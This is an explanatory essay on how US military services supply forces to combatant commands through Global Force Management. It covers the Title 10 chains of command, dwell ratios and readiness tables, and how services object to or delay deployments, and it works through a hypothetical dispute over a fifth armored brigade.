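# Global Force Management and the defense budget: how US military services supply combatant commands, and whether supply restrains command

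## Who builds US forces and who commands them

The US military services build forces, and the combatant commands direct them in operations. The services are the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and Coast Guard. They recruit, train and pay people and buy their equipment. Each combatant command is a headquarters that directs operations with forces from several services at once. Some commands cover a region, as US Central Command covers the Middle East, and others cover a function such as transport or cyber operations.

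Two processes connect the services that build forces to the commanders who use them. The Secretary of Defense ("the Secretary") uses Global Force Management (GFM) to decide which units go to which commander. The Defense Department uses Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE) to decide its spending, and therefore which units will exist in later years. Since September 2025 the Secretary has also used the title Secretary of War, under an executive order that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) treats as adding a secondary title.

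### One brigade, two headquarters

An armored brigade, for example, is an Army formation of several thousand soldiers with tanks and infantry fighting vehicles. The Army enlists the soldiers, buys the tanks and runs the exercises that prepare the brigade to fight. A chart in the U.S. Army War College's *Army Force Management Model* (2025) shows such a brigade going through periods of modernization and training before a mission for a combatant command.

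Suppose the Army sends a tank brigade to Poland for nine months under US European Command. The four-star officer who heads that command, not the Army's headquarters in Washington, decides where the brigade exercises, what it guards and, in a war, what it attacks. The Army still pays the soldiers and buys replacement engines for their tanks from its own budget, and Army boards still choose who gets promoted. After nine months the brigade goes home and the Army starts refitting it.

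A combatant commander normally commands a brigade through a service component command, which is a single-service headquarters inside the combatant command. For example, US Naval Forces Central Command is the Navy's component of Central Command. Funds also usually pass through the military departments to these components, which is why the Congressional Research Service found no public way for Congress to track spending by combatant command directly.

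A component commander can also answer to both a combatant commander and a service secretary. The Army's new Western Hemisphere Command, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, is to serve as the Army component of both Northern Command and Southern Command. It is also to include Army forces in the United States that remain under the Secretary of the Army.

### Two chains of command under one Secretary

Congress set the operational chain of command in Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces. Under section 162 (*Combatant commands*), the chain runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commander, unless the President directs otherwise. It does not include the service secretaries or service chiefs.

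For forces not assigned to a combatant command, the chain of command instead runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense and then to the civilian secretary of a military department. The three departments are the Army, the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, and the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The Coast Guard normally belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Each service's senior officer, its chief, assists the departmental secretary. The Army's chief of staff, for example, can influence what kind of brigade goes to Poland but cannot order it to advance.

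The Secretary is thus the lowest official with authority over both the Army and European Command. If the two disagree about the brigade, neither can overrule the other, so the Secretary has to settle the dispute, or the President if it reaches that level.

The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, is outside both chains. Under the U.S. Code's *Role of Chairman of Joint Chiefs of Staff* provision (section 163), the President may send communications to and from the combatant commanders through the Chairman, and the Secretary may ask the Chairman to oversee the commands' activities, but neither arrangement makes the Chairman a commander. The Chairman's influence comes from advice. The Chairman speaks for the combatant commanders on what their operations require, collects, evaluates and combines their requirements, and advises the Secretary on them individually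 and as a whole. The Chairman also heads the Joint Chiefs, whose members include the chiefs of the services that would have to meet those requirements.

### What the law lets each side do

Section 7011 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code places the Department of the Army under the authority, direction and control of the Secretary of Defense. Section 7013 lists twelve functions of the Secretary of the Army. Ten are recruiting, organizing, supplying, equipping, training, servicing, mobilizing, demobilizing, administering and maintaining. The other two cover the building and repair of military equipment, and of buildings and land. Sections 8013 and 9013 list the same functions for the secretaries of the Navy and the Air Force. None of the lists includes directing combat operations. Elsewhere in the Code, Congress made the Army responsible for preparing the land forces needed to fight a war.

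These powers are broad, but the Secretary of the Army holds them subject to the direction of the Secretary of Defense and to chapter 6 of Title 10, which covers combatant commands. The Secretary of the Army must also run the department so as to fulfill the commands' "current and future operational requirements". Until 2003 this duty applied only "to the maximum extent practicable". Congress struck those words, removing the most obvious statutory excuse for sending less than a commander needed. The Secretary of the Army owes the duty to the Secretary of Defense, so a commander who feels short of forces cannot enforce it against the Army and has to persuade the Secretary of Defense instead.

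Assignment is the lasting placement of forces under a combatant commander. Under section 162, the service secretaries assign forces as the Secretary of Defense directs. Before Congress rewrote this rule in 2016, it covered "all forces" except those carrying out a department's own functions and those in multinational peacekeeping organizations, so the default was assignment to a commander. The current U.S. Code covers "specified forces", and any forces the Secretary does not specify stay with their military department. For example, an armored brigade that the Secretary has not specified remains with the Army.

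Once the brigade has been assigned to a commander, only the Secretary can authorize its transfer out of that command, under procedures that the Secretary prescribes and the President approves. Without that authorization, the Army cannot bring the brigade home, even if it might want to do so for repairs, and a neighboring commander who might want to borrow it cannot take it.

Section 164, the U.S. Code provision titled *Commanders of combatant commands*, sets out a combatant commander's powers. Unless the President or the Secretary directs otherwise, the commander may give orders to assigned forces on all aspects of military operations, joint training and logistics. The commander may also organize those forces, set the chain of command within them and employ them as the mission requires. Some of these powers cover matters that seem to belong to the services. The commander coordinates and approves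 the parts of administration, support and discipline needed for the mission, including control of equipment, internal organization and training.

Combatant commanders also have some control over officers' careers. No officer may take a post directly below a combatant commander without that commander's agreement, unless the Secretary waives the requirement, and the commander may suspend any officer assigned to the command. A commander who finds these powers insufficient must promptly tell the Secretary, who is legally required to ensure they are sufficient. Congress kept these provisions when it last amended the section in December 2025, but it also required the President to notify Congress within five days of removing a combatant commander early and to give a reason.

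A brigade without fuel and spare parts soon stops moving, but section 165 of the U.S. Code's Title 10 limits a service's ability to restrain operations by withholding support. The military departments are responsible for the administration and support of the forces they assign, subject to the combatant commander's authority under section 164. The Secretary of Defense may also give all or part of that task to another part of the department, including a defense agency or a combatant command. A service that withheld support from an operation it disliked would be defying the commander's lawful authority and could lose the task. The commands still depend largely on what the services choose to buy, apart from a separate budget proposal for certain activities, such as joint exercises.

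### Four kinds of authority over a unit

Joint doctrine, the armed forces' shared operating principles, divides authority over a unit into four relationships. An order that moves a brigade must specify which relationship the receiving commander gets.

Combatant command authority is the full set of powers in section 164. Only combatant commanders hold it, and they can exercise it only over assigned forces and cannot delegate it. Officers abbreviate it to COCOM, but many writers, including the Congressional Research Service, use the same abbreviation for the commands themselves.

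Operational control is the part of that authority a commander needs to run operations. It covers organizing and employing forces, assigning tasks, setting objectives and giving the direction needed to accomplish the mission. A commander can delegate it to a subordinate. It does not normally include authority over logistics, administration, discipline, internal organization or unit training.

Tactical control is narrower still. It is the authority to direct a unit's movements and maneuvers in detail, within an operational area, for a particular mission or task. An officer with tactical control of the brigade could send it across a river but could not distribute its tank battalions to other units.

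Administrative control covers the other parts of running a unit: personnel, equipment, supply, individual and unit training, readiness and discipline. It normally follows the service's chain of command.

In the Polish example the brigade is on loan, so European Command's commander would typically receive operational control and pass it down to the Army component. Another headquarters might have tactical control for a two-week exercise. The Army would keep administrative control throughout. If the Secretary had assigned the brigade to European Command permanently, the Army would have less control, because European Command's commander would hold combatant command authority, which includes the power to approve administrative matters that affect the mission.

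### From Goldwater-Nichols to Global Force Management

The split grew out of an argument about military power after the Second World War. President Truman and others had concluded from the war that the services needed closer integration, but some feared that a fully integrated military might grow strong enough to threaten civilian control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the compromise was a Joint Chiefs of Staff that advised but did not command. The service chiefs had no command authority either, but their executive and administrative responsibilities for the combatant commands let them influence operations. This is the best historical evidence that whoever supports a force can gain some say over its use.

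Congress reduced that say over the following decades. In 1958 it removed the services from the operational chain of command, but the lines of authority stayed blurred in practice. The attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed in 1980, as did the Marine deployment to Beirut in 1983, and some observers blamed confusion about whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986, the source of most of the provisions described above.

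The act settled who commands a force, but not how the Secretary should choose when two commanders want the same brigade. For years the department found units for each request as it came in. In 2004 U.S. Joint Forces Command, itself a combatant command, said it had more than 80 percent of the combat-ready forces based in the continental United States, and it supplied other commanders from that pool. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan strained this case-by-case approach. Forces reached the theater too slowly, and troops in the early rotations got too little notice to prepare.

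The department introduced GFM in 2005. According to a U.S. Marine Corps order, GFM is meant to let the Secretary match forces to known requirements before planning and deployment preparations have to begin. At first, the Joint Staff, which works for the Chairman, checked whether a commander's request was valid, and Joint Forces Command then looked for a unit to fill it. This worked surprisingly well, according to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The department closed Joint Forces Command in 2011, but GFM continued.

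GFM now consists of five linked processes, according to Donnelly (2026), a Marine colonel who once ran the GFM branch at a combatant command. In directed readiness, the Secretary tells the services how many forces of each kind to keep ready, and to what standard. Assignment places forces with commanders to use as they see fit for their missions. Allocation lends commanders forces for a set period. Apportionment gives planners an estimate of the capabilities they could expect if a war plan went into effect, without promising particular units. Assessment is the Chairman's review of whether the results were balanced. Donnelly reports that allocation causes most of the friction, because new needs keep arising during the year and the supply of forces is limited.

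Outsiders cannot check all of the rules because the Secretary's governing guidance is classified, as the U.S. Space Force (2025) notes in its instructions. Public knowledge rests on unclassified manuals and service orders. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that defense leaders spread units thinly across the globe because they have too few forces to meet every demand and too little strategic direction to rank the demands consistently. If that is right, scarcity has not forced the Secretary to refuse commanders' requests as often as one might expect.

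### Whether a supplier can restrain a commander

A combatant commander can use only the forces that another institution has built and handed over. That institution has its own interests and its own view of the risks, so needing its cooperation could guard against rash or excessive use of force. The history gives some reason to doubt this, because Congress wrote the 1986 act to make commanders' authority over operations clear. Any restraint the services still exercise is therefore probably a by-product. The question is whether control of supply restrains command at all and, if so, how.

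A provider check is any power a supplier has to prevent, delay, limit or raise the cost of someone else's use of a resource. It can take five forms, some much stronger than others.

Title 10 gives the service secretaries no veto over the assignment of forces, since they assign forces as the Secretary of Defense directs. If the Army had a veto, it could keep a brigade in Texas even if European Command or the Secretary wanted it in Poland.

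Delay means that the brigade goes later, perhaps because its crews have to finish gunnery training first. How much this restrains a commander depends on how long the forces are needed. A three-month delay matters little for a deployment that will last ten years, but it has the same effect as a refusal in an emergency that will be over in six weeks.

A limit on quantity caps how much the user can have. The supplier may declare that it will keep no more than a certain number of brigades abroad at once, or the limit may be physical. If the Army has built ten armored brigades, the Secretary cannot get an eleventh this year by ordering one. Budget decisions made long before a crisis can therefore limit a commander more than an objection raised during it.

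In a market, a buyer gives up money to get something, but a combatant commander does not ordinarily pay for a brigade's time. The Army covers most of the soldiers' pay and the wear on the tanks. For a commander to feel a tradeoff, he or she would have to give up something else in exchange for the brigade, such as a different unit, or openly acknowledge a risk to a war plan.

If the Army objects to sending a brigade, it can appeal to the Secretary of Defense, just as a combatant commander can complain to the Secretary of insufficient authority. Under section 7013 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of the Army can also make recommendations to Congress about the Defense Department after informing the Secretary of Defense. An appeal leaves the decision to a superior, so it keeps the brigade at home only if the superior agrees, or until the superior answers.

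## How many forces are available, and who holds them at the start

Whether a commander gets a brigade depends in large part on how many the Army has that year, how many have just come home, and how many the Secretary has already placed under other commanders when the request arrives.

### Time at home

Troops need leave and training between deployments, and their equipment needs repair, so each service moves its units through a repeating schedule called a force generation cycle. The Space Force set out its cycle in *Space Force Guidance Memorandum (SPFGM) 2025-10-02, Operations Planning and Execution* (2025), issued in June 2025 and valid for at most one year. A combat detachment, the service's term for a unit that can deploy, spends six months in the Prepare phase, when its members take leave, restock supplies and train individually. It then spends twelve months in the Ready phase, doing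 advanced training and exercises, and six months in the Commit phase, working for a combatant commander. Each detachment is therefore available for six months in every 24, so the Space Force needs four detachments to keep one with a commander all the time.

Other Space Force units work for a commander without leaving home, for instance by operating satellites from a base in the United States. The service aims to have eight crews in each of these squadrons, with one in the Prepare phase, two in Ready and five in Commit. So five-eighths of the crews are working for a commander at any moment, compared with a quarter of the detachments. A crew that goes home after each shift presumably needs less recovery than one that has spent half a year overseas.

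The deployment-to-dwell ratio compares the time a unit spends deployed with the time it then spends at home, which the department calls dwell. The Space Force's detachments deploy for six months and stay home for eighteen, a ratio of 1:3.

Suppose the Army has twelve armored brigades and gives each two periods at home for every period abroad, a ratio of 1:2. Each brigade is away a third of the time, so the Army can keep 12/3 = 4 deployed. In general, a service with N units at a ratio of 1:d can keep N/(1 + d) deployed at once. At the Space Force's ratio of 1:3, the Army could keep three of its twelve brigades deployed.

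Now suppose that commanders ask for seven. The Secretary can approve four and turn down the other three, or can send more and accept less time at home. With nine-month tours, the choices look like this:

| Brigades deployed | Brigades at home | Ratio | Time at home after each tour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 1:3 | 27 months |
| 4 | 8 | 1:2 | 18 months |
| 6 | 6 | 1:1 | 9 months |
| 7 | 5 | 1:0.7 | about 6 months |

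Supplying six brigades, one fewer than requested, would halve the time units spend at home between deployments. To meet the full request for seven at a 1:2 ratio of deployed time to home time, this Army would need 21 brigades, nine more than it has.

Units use their time at home to get ready for the next deployment, so cutting it also cuts training. At a 1:1 ratio, a Space Force detachment would have six months at home between six-month deployments. The Prepare phase alone takes six months, so there would be no time for the advanced training that normally fills the following year.

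The formula describes how large a deployment the Army can sustain, but the Army could send more for a single period. Suppose it has been rotating its twelve brigades in three groups of four, and the Secretary orders six out at once. Four of the six will have had their full two periods at home, and the other two only one. When the six return, only two fully rested brigades will be left to replace them. A commander can thus get more forces in an emergency, but this leaves fewer rested forces for whoever needs them next. If the emergency continues, the Secretary has to choose between sending a smaller force and sending tired units.

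The Secretary sets the policy on dwell, and the Space Force bases the length of its phases on that policy. A unit in dwell cannot deploy unless the Secretary approves a waiver. The Space Force seeks waivers only as a last resort, and its Space Operations Command, which supplies its units to commanders, processes the requests. Because only the Secretary can waive the dwell ratio, it limits combatant commanders but only weakly constrains the Secretary.

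Ships need a different measure, because a ship can spend part of a year in a region. Under the Joint Staff's manual on allocation, a ship counts as the number of days it spends in a region divided by 365. A ship that is there all year except for 91 days of maintenance counts as 274/365, or 0.75. If the ships in a group average 73 days a year in the region, because maintenance, training and the voyage out and back take up the rest, each counts as 0.2. It then takes five of them to give a commander one ship there every day of the year.

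### Forces ordered ready in advance

A war can start at any point in the cycle, so the Secretary orders the services to keep some units ready at all times. These orders are directed readiness tables, set about two years ahead, which specify how many units of each kind must be ready and to what standard. According to Donnelly, they also specify how long the units must be ready.

The tables sort units by how soon a major war would require them. The immediate response force must be able to enter combat quickly and contest the enemy's objectives until the contingency response forces can take over. Follow-on forces meet longer-term needs. With this sorting, a service can concentrate money and training on the units that would fight first, while others rest or receive new equipment.

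The Secretary has to balance two risks in setting these numbers. If few units are ready, an enemy may achieve its aims before help arrives, which the department calls risk to strategy. Keeping many units ready all the time wears them out and delays their modernization, which the department calls risk to force. The department also uses the tables in budget planning, so an order for more ready brigades affects how the Army spends its money.

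For units that operate from their home stations, readiness depends heavily on equipment. The Space Force multiplies the number of items by their planned downtime to estimate how many will be unavailable. If it has ten identical ground antennas, each out of service for maintenance a fifth of the time, it lists two as follow-on forces and the other eight as threshold forces, the equipment it expects to have working.

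The same unit can be committed to both a war plan and a routine deployment. If European Command borrows a brigade from the immediate response force for a nine-month exercise program in Poland, that brigade may be in the wrong place or refitting when a war starts in Asia. Reed (2016), in *Advantages of Assigning Forces*, gives this as a reason for the Secretary to direct readiness both regionally and globally, to keep commanders from "mortgaging" their ability to respond to a crisis for everyday operations.

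The Joint Staff updates its apportionment estimates every three months. These estimates should lead commanders to take some account of supply before submitting requests, but do not prevent them from asking for more.

The services have some influence over all these figures because they supply the data. The Space Force, for example, enters its units' readiness into a shared database, which the Joint Staff uses to prepare both the readiness tables and the yearly list of assigned forces for the Secretary's approval. If a service reports that a unit has not finished training, it reduces the supply before any commander requests forces. But it would probably struggle to hide a ready unit for long, since the combatant commands and the Joint Staff use the same department-wide readiness reporting system.

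### Where each unit starts the year

Each year the Secretary signs a memorandum, "Forces for Unified Commands" (the "Forces For"), which lists the units assigned to each combatant command. It also lists service-retained forces, which are operational units that stay under their military department. A U.S. Marine Corps order describes the Secretary's assignment of forces as "inclusive of Service-retained forces". The Secretary therefore decides which brigades a service keeps, and can change that decision in the next memorandum.

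Each service also has institutional forces, such as the staff of its schools and recruiting offices. These do not normally deploy as units, although the Space Force draws on them first when a joint headquarters needs extra individuals.

The large pool of service-retained forces is fairly recent. According to Reed, all operating forces belonged to a combatant command before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. When the Defense Department closed Joint Forces Command in 2011, that command's forces returned to their military departments. The change let the Defense Department keep supplying rotating units to Central Command.

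A brigade's initial assignment determines who has to request it. If the Secretary has assigned it to European Command, that command's leader can use it for the command's authorized missions without requesting it from the Army. Central Command has to submit a request for the brigade, and European Command can object. The two commanders can also agree to move forces between their regions for a limited time without asking the Secretary. The U.S. Space Force gave the limit as 45 days in 2025, and the Joint Staff's 2026 manual extends it to 60 days.

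If the Army has retained the brigade, European Command and Central Command both have to request it, and neither can object that it is losing a unit. The Army can argue that the brigade is unready or overworked, and it can point to limits it has published in advance, but it has no operation of its own that would suffer.

Who holds Space Force forces depends on their phase. Forces in the Prepare and Ready phases are service-retained, so combatant commanders have no claim on crews that are still training. Once crews finish training, the service offers them to combatant commands for the Commit phase and gives up its operational claim on them. This arrangement would be harder to apply to an armored brigade, because a commander planning a war in Europe may want influence over the brigade's training long before it arrives.

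### Whether commanders should hold more of the force

Reed, then an Army lieutenant colonel, wanted the department to assign all operating forces to combatant commands, partly because he thought this would make them more competent. A brigade with a lasting tie to European Command would learn the region's terrain, languages and allied armies, and its officers could help write the plans they might have to carry out. Division and corps planning staffs are largely idle when their units are not on operations, and Reed wanted them to work on these plans too. Assigned units would also have a joint commander responsible for their joint training. Reed wrote that since Joint Forces Command closed, service-retained units had trained with other services through "happenstance or buddy networks".

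Commands without assigned forces also knew little about resources beyond the next year or so, which limited what they could contribute to longer-term budgets. Reed expected commanders with assigned forces to plan as far ahead as the services do and to negotiate better with them over funding.

When Central Command asked for a retained unit that was ready and available, the unit's service had "no counterargument", because the unit had no competing mission. Reed believed this was one reason Army units based in the continental United States had deployed more often than was good for them since 2011. A commander whose own mission depended on the unit would have a reason to object, so restraint would come from another command instead of the service supplying the unit. The board of senior officers that reviews such transfers would then have to weigh one command's needs against the other's.

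Reed's evidence is that commands with many assigned forces, such as Pacific Command, rarely asked for more, while Central Command asked often. This is weak support, because Central Command was fighting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and would have needed many extra troops however the Secretary had divided the force in advance. Joint Forces Command also complicates the argument, because its role was to supply units to other commanders, and having forces assigned to it gave it little reason to refuse. Reed's mechanism requires a command whose own mission would suffer if it lost the forces. Donnelly cites a Joint Staff expert who held much the same view as Reed on the narrower claim that better placement at the start means fewer transfers later.

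Some officers opposed wider assignment because they expected the services to lose control of their own units. Reed replied that the services would keep administrative control, that no brigade would have to move to a new base, and that a unit's readiness would still rise and fall with its service's cycle. The commander would have to plan around the months when the unit was not ready.

The more serious objection is that dividing the force makes it harder to concentrate in one region. At a ratio of 1:2, a single pool of the twelve brigades can keep four deployed, and all four can go to whichever region needs them most. If the Secretary divides the brigades equally among three commands, the total supply is the same, but each command has four and can sustain only 4/3, or one brigade continuously and a second for a third of the time. A commander who suddenly needs four deployed must then persuade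 two colleagues, who have plans of their own, to provide the rest.

Reed answered that the Secretary can transfer any unit at any time and can overrule a commander who objects. Commanders would also need fewer transfers, because those who used forces most would already have them. This is convincing for demands that planners can foresee, but less so for a crisis in a region that received few forces because nobody expected trouble there. Even a short dispute could then delay forces when time matters. Specialization might add to the problem, since a brigade that has spent years preparing for Norwegian winters knows less about the Persian Gulf. But Reed doubted that units without a region were more versatile, and thought they simply knew less about every theater.

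In 2016, the year Reed's article appeared, Congress instead rewrote the assignment rule, giving the large pool of forces retained by the services a firmer legal basis.

Wider assignment would also remove a restraint. A commander who requests a brigade must explain what it is for, and someone else can object, so a commander who already holds one can use it more easily. Reed acknowledged this risk and listed several limits: the services would still budget for routine operations, the Secretary's rules on time at home would still apply, and the Secretary would define which missions needed separate approval. Within those limits, European Command could send its own brigade on repeated exercises without having to justify keeping it, while Central Command would find the same brigade harder to borrow.

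## How a service can resist a request, and what overrides it

A service can start resisting before any commander has asked for a unit and continue after the Secretary has ordered the unit to go, but it can never simply refuse. Under the Joint Staff's 2026 manual on allocation, a service can object at almost every step, but its superiors can go ahead anyway.

### Red lines

Service red lines are published limits beyond which a service says that supplying more forces is too risky. The imaginary Army with twelve armored brigades, which can keep four deployed at a 1:2 ratio, might publish four as its red line. Commanders would then know that the Army will object to a request for a fifth, and some may ask for less.

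Publishing the limit early helps the Army, because a limit announced in the spring is hard to dismiss in the autumn as an excuse for frustrating one particular commander. But the Army sets the limit itself, and a service that wants more time for modernization has a reason to set it low.

The Secretary may order a service past its red lines, so they are much weaker than the physical limit on how many brigades exist.

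### Naming a unit

When a commander requests forces, a body called a joint force coordinator asks the services and other possible suppliers to nominate a unit, then recommends which units should fill the request. The Army can offer a substitute, such as an infantry brigade in place of an armored one. Sometimes this solves the problem, since a commander who wanted tanks to guard an airfield may manage well with infantry. The offer also forces the commander to explain why the mission needs tanks.

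Even if a service offers no forces, the coordinator may demand an "if directed to source" nomination, which names the unit the service would send if the Secretary ordered it to. The service can still object, but the Secretary then knows which unit to order. A service that doesn't reply to the coordinator is treated as able to supply the forces, so a reluctant staff can't hold up a deployment by leaving a message unanswered.

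A service also may not make a nomination conditional on the commander paying for it. The Army cannot offer a brigade on condition that Central Command covers fuel and repairs. A commander who had to pay for these might ask for a battalion instead, so the rule removes the most direct way for a service to make its forces costly to use. The Army can only describe the costs to senior leaders, who may or may not give them weight.

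### Putting an objection in front of the Secretary

The Army describes the effects of filling a request as risks. Crews may miss gunnery training, a tank upgrade may slip by a year, or too few rested brigades may remain for a war plan. The requesting commander describes the risk of going without the forces. These risks are hard to compare because the delayed upgrade is fairly certain but its effects may not appear for years, while an attack on a weakly defended base may never happen but could kill many people within hours.

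If the coordinator still recommends sending the brigade, the Army can nonconcur, which means formally objecting. Combatant commanders and agency directors can nonconcur too, for instance when they would lose a unit. The objection reaches the Secretary only with a risk statement signed by the service chief, commander or director, so an Army colonel who thinks the deployment is foolish has to persuade the chief of staff to sign. This probably keeps the number of objections down and gives those that get through more weight. The Secretary would soon pay less attention to a chief who signed one for every disputed unit.

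The dispute can go to boards of generals and admirals, and then to the Joint Chiefs, before the Secretary decides. The Army's chief of staff can argue the case in person before the Joint Chiefs, while the Chairman speaks for the combatant commanders.

The Chairman may well side with the commander, but section 151 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code protects a chief who disagrees. A member of the Joint Chiefs may give the Chairman an opinion that contradicts the Chairman's advice. The Chairman must present both at the same time, according to PolicyRisk's plain-language summary, *Title 10, §151*. So the Chairman cannot recommend a deployment and wait until the Secretary has signed to mention the Army's objection. The Chairman must also keep the advice from being delayed, so a chief cannot stall a decision by continuing to dissent.

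Chiefs, alone or together, may also advise the President, the National Security Council or the Secretary without going through the Chairman. They must first inform the Secretary and the Chairman, but the section does not require them to get permission. They may also make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary.

A chief would be unlikely to do either over a single brigade, because the President can remove a member of the Joint Chiefs. As with a combatant commander, the President must notify Congress within five days of removing a member early and explain why. This requirement makes it harder to dismiss a dissenting chief quietly, but does not prevent the dismissal.

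Section 151 protects only members of the Joint Chiefs. Combatant commanders and agency directors escalate objections under the department's own allocation rules, which the Secretary can change.

### After the order

After a service, command or agency has received an order to supply a unit, it can file a reclama, a formal request for relief from that order. The Army might file one if a brigade due to deploy in October failed its final exercise in August, or if a flood damaged its vehicles.

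Only the Secretary, or someone acting with the Secretary's authority, can grant relief from the Secretary's order. The Army is more likely to get relief if something has changed since the order, especially if it can offer another unit, than if it repeats an argument the Secretary has already considered. Military orders normally stand until someone with authority changes them, so the Army has to keep preparing the brigade while it waits.

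### Transfers that need consent, and orders that skip the process

In a crisis, two combatant commanders may arrange transfers of up to 60 days between themselves. The provider can refuse, but it is usually the other commander rather than a service. If Central Command urgently needs fighter aircraft, its commander can ask European Command for a squadron based in Germany. If European Command's commander refuses, the squadron stays there unless the Secretary orders the transfer at Central Command's request.

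The 60-day limit also helps the borrower. The Secretary's Orders Book, the package of draft orders awaiting signature, goes to the Secretary about every three weeks, so at least two books would normally go up within 60 days. Central Command could use one to ask to keep the squadron. By then the aircraft would be flying missions, and taking them away might look more dangerous than leaving them. A lending commander who expects this has a reason to refuse at the start. The Air Force would have to repair the aircraft afterwards, but the transfer depends on agreement between the two commanders.

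A commander can also get help without receiving any forces. In a support relationship, a common superior directs one commander to assist another, and the units that help stay under their own commander. For example, a European Command destroyer in the eastern Mediterranean might shoot down missiles aimed at a base in Central Command's region. Since the destroyer stays under European Command, the arrangement requires no allocation order to which the Navy could object. Joint doctrine still generally lets the supporting commander choose which forces to use and how.

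In an emergency the Secretary can give a verbal order, and staff can complete the paperwork later. A service chief can still object by telephone, but the process restrains the most rushed decisions least, because there may be no time for the boards to meet or for anyone to work out how the deployment affects later rotations.

### An imaginary dispute over a fifth brigade

The Army with twelve armored brigades is about to send four abroad for nine months: two to Europe, one to South Korea and one to Kuwait. Its published red line is four. Militias have begun firing rockets at US bases in the Middle East, and Central Command asks for a second armored brigade to leave at the same time as these four.

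The red line has a small effect. Central Command's planners know the Army will object, so they consider asking for one battalion, but they decide a battalion would be too weak and request the full brigade.

The Army offers an infantry brigade that has had its full time at home. Central Command replies that it needs tanks. The coordinator then demands an "if directed to source" nomination, and the Army names an armored brigade that came home nine months ago and expected to stay another nine. The Army has now shown that it could supply a fifth brigade, so it has to argue that the risk is too high.

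Its planners work out how the extra tour would leave too few rested brigades for later departures:

| Months from now | Brigades leaving | Leaving after 9 months at home instead of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 18 | 4 | 1 |
| 27 | 4 | 0 |

One extra tour therefore leads to three early departures before the rotation recovers. The Secretary could avoid the second and third by sending only three brigades at month 9 and leaving one post abroad empty until month 18.

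The Army's chief of staff signs a risk statement that includes both options, and nonconcurs. Central Command's request had seemed to take nothing from other commanders, but when the dispute reaches a board of senior officers, European Command's representative realizes that the empty post would probably be in Europe and objects as well.

Neither the board nor the Joint Chiefs can agree. The Chairman recommends sending the brigade and includes the Army chief's disagreement with the recommendation. The Secretary orders the brigade to Kuwait, waives the rest of its time at home, and accepts a nine-month gap in Europe. The Army has failed to stop the deployment, but by objecting it has avoided two further early departures.

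Three weeks later, mechanics find faulty transmissions in a third of the brigade's tanks. The Army files a reclama and proposes another brigade that came home at the same time. The Secretary changes the order, and Central Command gets its tanks ten days late. If the Army had used the reclama only to repeat that five brigades were too many, the Secretary would have had little reason to reconsider.

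If a rocket had killed forty soldiers on the day of the request, the Secretary might have ordered the brigade out by telephone that evening, before the Army's planners had finished their table. The shortage at month 9 would still have come, but European Command might have learned about it only after the brigade had gone.

### Whether this is a provider check

One can reply that the Army in this example had no check at all, since it only gave information to a superior, who made the decision. *MCO 3120.12A*, the U.S. Marine Corps order on GFM, similarly describes the process as a way for the Secretary to make "risk-informed decisions". A Secretary who is determined to send a brigade can do so whatever the Army reports, and a memorandum from the Army might have been enough to dissuade one who already had doubts.

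This reply is largely right about the Secretary, but the process does restrain combatant commanders. Central Command's commander has to ask for a brigade that the Army has retained, and the Army, which knows the most about the brigade's condition, can respond before the Secretary decides. The Army contributes to the restraint because the Secretary, who makes the decision, may not know of a reason to refuse until the Army objects.

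A formal objection also does more than an ordinary memorandum, because the Chairman must present a chief's dissent with the advice it disputes, and the signed risk statement leaves a record. If an exhausted brigade later suffers a disaster, investigators could find that the Army's chief had warned the Secretary. A Secretary who worries about that will be slower to overrule the chief, but the objection does not prevent the Secretary from signing the order.

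The process may also cause some delay, since an order that misses one Orders Book waits about three weeks for the next. In an emergency, though, the Secretary can avoid the wait with a verbal order.

A larger weakness is that the services' strongest objections concern wear on their units. Red lines and time at home show the Secretary how much the Army can bear, but have little to do with whether a mission is wise. The Army would have a much stronger case against sending a fifth brigade on a sensible mission than against sending a fourth on a reckless one. Its chief may criticize the reckless mission as a member of the Joint Chiefs, but the Army's control of the brigade gives that advice no extra legal force.

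### Whether the process gives commanders too much

Lee (2022), then a senior fellow at the Air Force Association's Mitchell Institute, reports in *The U.S. Military's Force-Management Tug-of-War* that some critics find the process too agile, meaning that it responds too readily to commanders. The Secretary signs an order whenever forces move from one combatant command to another, which can happen many times a day. Each order may be reasonable on its own, but together they can leave US forces in places that do not match the government's stated priorities. Some critics blame the high number of requests from commanders.

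Lee also describes the damage that quick changes can do. The department may cut short or cancel a planned exercise with an ally because of a crisis elsewhere. Unplanned deployments use up operations and maintenance money, leaving less for the modernization and larger forces the services want for deterring China and Russia.

General Charles Q. Brown and General David Berger, then the Air Force chief of staff and the Marine Corps commandant, wanted a "holistic, rigorous, and analytical framework" for deciding between competing demands. As service heads, both had an institutional interest in restraining commanders' requests, but their diagnosis could still be right. The department's Global Posture Review, a study of where US forces should be stationed, also mentioned a framework for imposing discipline.

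Lee agreed that the process needed better analysis but opposed using a framework to restrict the Secretary or the commanders. Lee thought officials might ignore weak restrictions, while strong ones might limit the Secretary's options or stop commanders from asking for forces they needed. Commanders concentrate on threats they might have to fight immediately, while services think more about readiness and equipment in later years. Lee thought this tension was healthy and made the process agile. Lee took Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a month before the article appeared, as a reminder that leaders cannot rely on fixed plans.

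This is a good argument against a rigid cap on requests, but a weaker one against requiring commanders to rank their requests or say what they would give up. Commanders could still ask for anything, and the Secretary would have a better idea of what they needed most.

Lee instead wanted commanders to support their requests with evidence of how adversaries and allies had reacted to earlier deployments. Indo-Pacific Command was already experimenting with machine learning to look for patterns in those reactions. Lee acknowledged that deterrence is hard to measure because it depends on perception. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. The United States often sends forces when tension is already rising, so a simple correlation could make deployments appear to cause the trouble they were meant to prevent.

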